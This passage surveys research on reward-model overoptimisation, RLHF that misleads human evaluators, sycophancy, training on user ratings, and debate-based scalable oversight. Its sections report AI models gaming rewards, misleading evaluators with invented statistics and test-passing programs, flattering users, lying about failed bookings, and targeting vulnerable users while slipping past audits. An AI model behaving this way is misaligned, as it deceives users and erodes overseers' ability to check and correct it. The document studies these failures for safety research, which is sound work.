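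They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model. They compared the two methods using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

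With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α reflects how quickly optimisation helps and β how strongly it later does harm. Both depend on the method and on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

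The best-of-n formula implies that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and that the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. If the peak comes at 1,000 answers per prompt, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion, which would be too expensive in practice. With reinforcement learning, the formula implies that the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. In these experiments d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain after about 2,700, if the formula holds that far.

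Developers would like to stop at the peak, but they can't locate it from the proxy score alone, because calculating it requires α and β, which come from the gold scores. Without a gold model, they would have to keep collecting new human judgements during training and watch for a decline. A common precaution is a KL penalty, which deducts reward for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

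Better reward models helped more. Gold scores declined less when the proxy reward models were larger, and more data also improved the scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size did little better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger language model reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one, though the experiments compared only two sizes.

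Their formula can also be used to estimate the benefit of repeated feedback. If developers divide the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd·log k. A single run stopped at its best point gains exactly βd, so splitting it into two rounds would increase that gain by 69%. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it cannot hold for very many short rounds because the formula is inaccurate near the start of a run. It still supports the conclusion from the model with regular reviews that revising a proxy in time matters more than choosing a good one once.

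Noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each additional proxy point then adds half a point of true value on average, so the proxy overstates the gain, but raising it does no harm. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping. They had seen models produce very long answers for this reason in other experiments.

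Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fit the results, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact shape. It is also unclear how much further developers can optimize if they collect more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of data without finding an explicit law for it.

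The gold model is a weak stand-in for people in that it is right by definition, so the experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels. If the labels came from people who preferred answers that merely looked good, there would also be a gap between the labels and the answers' actual quality, which Gao and colleagues say their setup does not capture.

### Why strong optimisation finds the overrated answers

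Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the decline from the mathematics of training with a KL penalty. In the ideal case, such training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward model's score and λ is the size of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

In an invented example, a language model gives three kinds of answers: good ones worth 1, mediocre ones worth 0 and flawed ones worth −1. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the flawed ones a 2. Only 1% of the answers are flawed before training.

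| Penalty λ | Good | Mediocre | Flawed | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 61% | 37% | 2% | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 10% | 12% | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 47% | 1% | 52% | 1.51 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, and true value rises with the proxy score. As the penalty shrinks, the flawed answers take over, although they were initially rare. The reward model scores them 3 points too high, which makes their odds e^(3/λ) times what they would be with the correct score of −1. That factor is about 20 when λ is 1 and about 160,000 when λ is 0.25. A developer who spot-checked the language model before training would probably have missed the problem, since 99 out of 100 answers had accurate scores.

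A popular remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this works if the models' errors cancel out on average. The remaining loss then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, so nine models would cut it to about a third. But if all nine overrate the flawed answers by 3, their average does too, and training gives the same result as it would with one model. Shared errors are likely because developers often build the reward models from the same base model. Models that learn from the same evaluators will also share those evaluators' blind spots.

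The theory assumes ideal training, which real methods only approach. In tests on summarisation and on safe answers to harmful prompts, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each distance, whereas three widely used training methods fell well short. At the largest distances, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt. These tests compared how efficiently each method raises the reward model's score, and a more efficient method also exploits the reward model's errors more efficiently.

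### When training makes evaluators worse

A reward model is easier to fool than a person, and people can reject the bad answers they spot. Answers that also fool people are a more serious problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such answers, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a programming problem. The program counted as correct if it passed every test in the dataset, which had an average of 34 tests per problem. Evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

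The evaluators were reasonably qualified. To judge answers to questions, Wen and colleagues kept 35 of the 45 people they first hired, all native English speakers and most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. To judge programs, they kept 10 of 20, all students with experience in Python. They dropped people who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. They also paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. In each task, evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 problems from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

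The experiment used three training rewards. A general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A task-specific reward model learned from the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments about such passages without a time limit. The programming task had too little human data to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

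| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so the increase there does not come from a change in which problems the model could solve. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

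The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF, 558 seconds instead of 540. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often used irrelevant evidence or contradicted themselves halfway through. Afterwards, they were consistent and supported errors with invented statistics or selected quotations. Wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the evaluator rejected a program from before RLHF that passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and approved one from after RLHF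 that passed 26.8%.

To find out whether RLHF always has this effect, Wen and colleagues also trained models that earned a reward only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators approved wrong answers far less often than they did after training on the imperfect rewards. On the question-answering task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well. So the problem came mainly from the feedback rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

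These results undermine the assumption, made in several of the models discussed so far, that the person's reliability is fixed. In the off-switch game, for instance, a robot has reason to wait for a person who is right often enough. But with the task-specific reward, training that was supposed to improve the system lowered the evaluators' accuracy in checking it from 57% to 42%.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to current systems. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was already modest in 2024. The programming reward also encouraged programs that pass simple tests and fail hard ones, although real people then approved them. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, and they asked only whether an answer was right or wrong, so more detailed feedback might be more reliable.

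Any experiment of this kind also needs a separate standard for judging the answers. Wen and colleagues could tell misleading answers from good ones because they had an answer key, just as Gao and colleagues had the gold model. Developers most need human judgement where no key exists, as with a research plan or a piece of advice. There, the same rise in approval could mean real progress or better persuasion, and researchers could not use this method to tell which. The method also cannot show what goal a model has learned, because a model that pursues approval would produce the same figures as one that has merely picked up a confident style.

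### Agreement as a way to win approval

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is another way to win approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five of the assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often apologised when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%.

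Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to see whether human feedback was responsible. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these descriptions to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of being chosen. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

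In a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 popular misconceptions and wrote or generated replies that either corrected the user or agreed persuasively. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so users who do might be worse judges.

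Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues told a model to flatter and let the reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers, flattery became less common. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when this stage began. Human preferences can therefore explain why training failed to remove the behaviour, but they don't fully explain its origin.

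In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models (before any training as an assistant) to released ones. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every version that had been through later training. When the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This suggests that they were responding to the objection without weighing it against what they had learned. But later training usually begins with imitation of example answers, so the pattern alone does not show that human ratings cause this behavior.

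Changing an answer is not always a fault, since the user may be right. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, review the field and object that researchers define sycophancy in five different ways without checking how people perceive the answers. Their objection matters less where the user's claim is plainly false, as with the misconceptions, than it does for praise of a poem, where there is no correct amount.

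### Training on users' own ratings

Companies have a reason to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because these are free and paid evaluators are expensive. An update released in 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users and studied what training on user feedback might lead to.

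The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from its latest conversations. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful plans, including violence and drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

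Not every real user would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model still learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while behaving well with the other 98%. A random sample of 50 conversations would contain no vulnerable user about 36% of the time, so an auditor could easily miss the problem.

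Paid evaluators are safer in this respect. The model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share.

Two countermeasures had limited success. Adding examples from safety datasets did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which the filter did not flag as harmful.

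Standard tests did not reveal the damage either. The most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores, but the model remained harmful. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so an evaluator would have found bad arguments in the reasoning but rarely an admission of bad intent.

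No real users took part in these experiments; involving them would have meant giving them harmful advice. The researchers chose settings in which harmful answers would earn good ratings, so the results do not show how often training on real ratings would go wrong. Their descriptions of vulnerable users also mentioned traits such as gullibility, although the model still singled these users out in a version without such hints.

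AI judges could recognise the most blatant behaviour, such as encouraging violence, if they saw conversations like those used in training, but other conversations might never trigger it. Williams and colleagues note that only those who trained the model can run this check, because outside testers do not have the training conversations.

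## Experiments on helping people judge work they could not judge alone

AI systems can help people judge other AI systems' work, for example by pointing out a flaw that a person would have missed. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight, and many other researchers call it scalable oversight. Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the system's reasons for producing an output and could reflect on it without limit. In one of their examples, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract several thousand pages long, but if a second AI system points to a few faulty lines, a person can judge those lines quickly.

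This aim concerns outer alignment. A system could still learn the wrong goal from good feedback, a problem Shah and colleagues leave to other parts of their plan.

### Critics and smaller questions

The simplest kind of help is a critic, an AI model that lists the faults in an output before a person rates it. Saunders and colleagues trained one in 2022, and Shah and colleagues report that its critiques consistently helped people find problems in written text. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train critics to find bugs in code written by AI models. Raters who had a critic caught more bugs than raters who worked alone. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the critic also outperformed individual people, and that a person working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. Critics also sometimes invent faults, so someone still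 has to check what they report.

Another approach is to break a task into parts that people can check. In factored cognition, a person divides a hard problem into smaller ones that do not take too long to solve. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this method as closely related to debate. In iterated amplification, which builds on factored cognition, a person answers a hard question by combining AI systems' answers to easier ones. Developers train a system on the combined answers, and that system then helps with still harder questions. Recursive reward modelling uses RLHF to train assistants on simpler problems and then uses those assistants on harder ones. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is deciding what the simpler problems should be.

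### Debate between two systems

A person may be unable to tell whether a critic is right, and a second system can then criticise the critic. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this into a game:

- Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
- They take turns making short statements.
- A person decides which system gave the most useful true information, and that system wins.

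Training rewards each system for winning the debate. In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The person never hears most of the possible arguments. But if both sides always make their best move, the outcome of this one line of argument is evidence about all the others, much as a single game of Go between two professionals is evidence about who is stronger.

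To work out how much a judge could gain from this, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a fast algorithm H, which says yes or no. Fast means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If Alice makes a statement x about a question q and Bob replies with y, Alice can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn in a debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the statements it can settle. "AI safety via debate" proves in Theorem 1 that perfect play in a debate with enough turns can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Without a debate, the same judge could check answers only to problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to verify.

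Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice has to state how many primes there are below 2^30 (about a billion) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it the same way, and so on. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

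The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and it allows the judge to be chosen to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They argue that debate in practice depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test. They were also unsure whether people would give up a false belief, or follow a debate about mathematics they had never seen.

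Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits and a program as the judge. Given six random pixels, the program identified the digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest and a dishonest system each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest system won for 88.9% of the images, where winning meant beating the dishonest system on all nine wrong digits. When the dishonest system didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest one won 74.4% of the time.

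A liar who can change their story has a similar advantage in longer debates. Shah and colleagues describe a remedy called cross-examination. A debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether a statement is true. Any contradiction between that answer and the opponent's other statements counts against the opponent.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half is wrong because he has unlimited computing power, which real systems lack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the resulting problem of obfuscated arguments with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number is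 not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. To find a false one, he would have to factor the number. No efficient method for that is publicly known, so he will probably challenge a range where Alice is right. Obfuscated arguments also emerged in earlier experiments.

In their reply, prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

- Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
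- Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
- Alice says whether a probability is too high or too low, and picks a subclaim to split further.
- At the last level, human judgement settles the matter.

Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly said whether his estimate was too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 0.1 probability of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she hides the flaw again at the next level, it will be off by about 0.01, so hiding the flaw earns her almost nothing.

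An honest Alice can still win if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if a chance of at most ε that each subclaim is wrong leads to a chance of at most ρε that the conclusion is wrong. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of studies found a drug effective, and the claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps is wrong has a ρ of 100. If every correct argument Alice can find has too high a ρ, she loses even though she is right, because the method tends to reject claims it cannot settle.

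The main theorem compares Alice's rewards in the two cases. With d levels of splitting below the original claim, an honest Alice expects at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If she is right with probability P, Bob has a strategy that holds her average reward to at most

P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that he can shrink by computing more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on it can be very large. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, guaranteeing that Alice is right more than 95% of the time requires an η of about 0.00004. The bound grows with 1/η², which is about 650 million, before other factors. Bob may need far less in practice. The proof itself has also needed repair. An earlier version defined stability wrongly, which invalidated the main theorem, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

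Both theorems treat the human judgement at the end as correct. They guarantee only that the winning answer agrees with what people's judgements of the small steps imply. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, a perfect debate will carry that mistake into the conclusion.

### Debates before human judges

Researchers cannot yet test debate on systems that far exceed people in every respect, so early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The judge had to answer a question about a text but could see only short, verified quotations from it. Shah and colleagues review the results. In two 2022 studies, Parrish and colleagues found that one- or two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues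 found that debates between stronger language models helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges.

These gains may have come mainly from the quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly.

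Later studies used questions about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. After a debate, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and sceptics gained as much as the others. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%.

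Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Guessing at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points.

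When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of groups of judges and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. Judges who were very sure of their verdict were also right more often. About a quarter of the judges put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of that group were right.

A debater can also win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. In some debates, one side used longer speeches, jargon, logical fallacies or a strong first impression (anchoring). These techniques shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study had too few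 readers to establish an effect for any single technique.

Two features of the design may have exaggerated the shift. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or the padding, as it would have an incentive to do in a real debate. The result shows that style can sway human judges, but not how well an alert opponent could counter it.

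### Which kinds of help make raters more accurate

In many debate experiments, the single adviser is wrong half the time, so trusting it is a bad strategy. People who check a real system usually know that it is right most of the time, so they are tempted to defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with a version of GPT-4. In their first experiment, 192 people answered hard questions with help from the model, which was right on 75% of them. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but did not help overall. In the second experiment, people who checked the model's answers through online research became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

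Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. On factual questions, participants did worse if they exchanged more than one message with the model. Some of their success could be explained by a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy doesn't require skill at spotting a model's errors, and its advantage shrinks as models come to know more of what people know.

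Jain and colleagues tested which information from an AI assistant helps raters decide whether sentences from Google's Gemini models are accurate. On a set of 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker that searched the web was right on 87.7%, and individual raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of raters was right on 71.3%. Leaving those 280 sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

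Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. Accuracy improved significantly only when raters saw the search results and quotations from the sources, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the fact-checker was right, reaching 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", like a one-turn debate, made no significant difference. With the quotations and a majority vote, raters and the fact-checker together reached 91.3%.

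By a later round, practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and the complete output, with its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found the same danger on a wider range of tasks. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The plurality vote of three raters was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The raters and the model often erred on different items, so a rule that always chose the correct judgement when either had it would have reached 78.0%. None of the rules that Shi and colleagues tried consistently came close to that figure.

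They also tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, a model divided the task into subtasks and suggested answers to the subtasks it was confident about.

| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% |
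| Candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the first covers individual raters on items where the AI was unsure. The last column matters most for oversight, since a person who agrees with the AI's mistakes provides no check on them. Overall accuracy does not show this loss, since it rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with subtasks while raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Raters without help recognised 89.7% of one set of unsafe agent plans, while raters who saw candidate answers recognised 81.2%. The assistants could not search the web, which may explain some of the harm, and Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove cause and effect.

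### As the gap in ability widens

Help also has to keep working as AI systems improve. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this with four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding backdoors in code, and wargames. They measured the skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in debate at a given gap, but success declined in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

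Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, where people oversee a slightly stronger system, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. Smaller steps make each stage easier but add more stages that can fail. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, all five stages of a five-stage chain succeed about 59% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge decide whether a stronger model has solved a programming or logic problem. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. A single critique gave almost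 all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that critics help under these two conditions.

Replacing human judges with weaker AI models is also risky because debate can make a weak judge less accurate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

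### Work that nobody can check

All these experiments relied on an answer key, which is missing where people most need amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues add that a system's reasons may come from statistical patterns that have no short description in words, in which case a debater could not state those reasons.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a system to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. Lang and Forré describe a solution as a "reporter" that a person can question about anything the system knows. In their model, a person with this reporter would understand events as well as the system does, and the ambiguity in their feedback would disappear.

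Training a reporter is hard because developers may not be able to tell from the training cases what it has learned to report. Suppose they train one for the refund agent on cases where they know whether the customer received the money. It could learn to report what the agent knows about the payment, or what a person would conclude from the log. Both kinds of reporter get every training case right as long as the log is accurate. They differ only when the log is misleading and nobody has noticed, which is when people would need the reporter.

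Better feedback may therefore not be enough, and training may also need a constraint that favours the first kind of reporter. Burns and colleagues tried one in 2022 by searching a model's internal activity for a feature that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. The method sometimes separated true statements from false ones. But Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition just as well, and that in practice the method finds whichever feature is most prominent in the data.

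Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply a similar worry to AI safety research. Some researchers hope that AI agents will do much of this research and help assess whether the next generation of agents is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Many of the tasks involved have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed, so human approval does not show that the work is correct. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a powerful one.

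Training on approval can also leave the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 10% of an agent's reports contain an error that reviewers notice and another 10% contain one that they miss. Training that removes every noticed error would raise approval from 90% to 100%, but one report in ten would still be wrong, and the same reviewers could not find the remaining errors by reading more reports. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make different mistakes from people, and that agents with the same training are likely to share them.

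Even correct reports can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that, before any research, there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Ten reports are then written, and each doubles the odds that it isn't. If the reports are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is, the chance is about 5%. Science often recovers from shared mistakes, as physics did when it gave up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. But an overconfident safety assessment might lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

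Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, doubt that existing methods solve this. Breaking an assessment into parts leaves some parts that still need difficult judgements, and they know of no method that satisfactorily combines uncertain parts that depend on one another.

Those who expect amplified oversight to work can reply that the person has to judge only the disputed point, not the whole, and that an opponent with the same abilities as the author has an incentive to expose errors the person would never notice. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a task is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Prover-estimator debate also partly addresses how to combine the parts, since Bob's probabilities can express how a few subclaims depend on one another, although the bound on his work grows exponentially with their number. When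 the debate cannot settle the matter, it rejects the argument, which is the safer mistake in a safety assessment. Shah and colleagues chose to focus on debate partly because they are more hopeful about improving feedback than about controlling how systems generalise from poor feedback.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental support for this reply. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and no access to the correct answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. A still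 weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

The difference in peak accuracy is small. The stability matters more, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. But debate alone did not produce this stability. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think critics will probably exploit the judge in such ways by default. A word limit also prevents the critic from explaining subtle points, which a safety assessment might well require.

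## Experiments on finding the goals a trained system has

Debate and critics can improve people's judgement of a system's work. But even a system trained only on correct judgements could learn a goal that nobody intended, because people judge its behaviour, and several goals can lead to the same behaviour.

### Why the same feedback fits several goals

Suppose the shop's refund agent has learned one of three goals: to pay customers what the shop owes them, to pay customers who complain at length, or to pay whatever the staff would approve. The staff review 100 of its decisions and judge each one correctly. Justified complaints tend to be long, so an agent that rewards length makes a visible mistake in only one decision out of 20. An agent that seeks approval makes no visible mistakes, because it would pay the wrong amount only where the staff are mistaken or can't see what happened.

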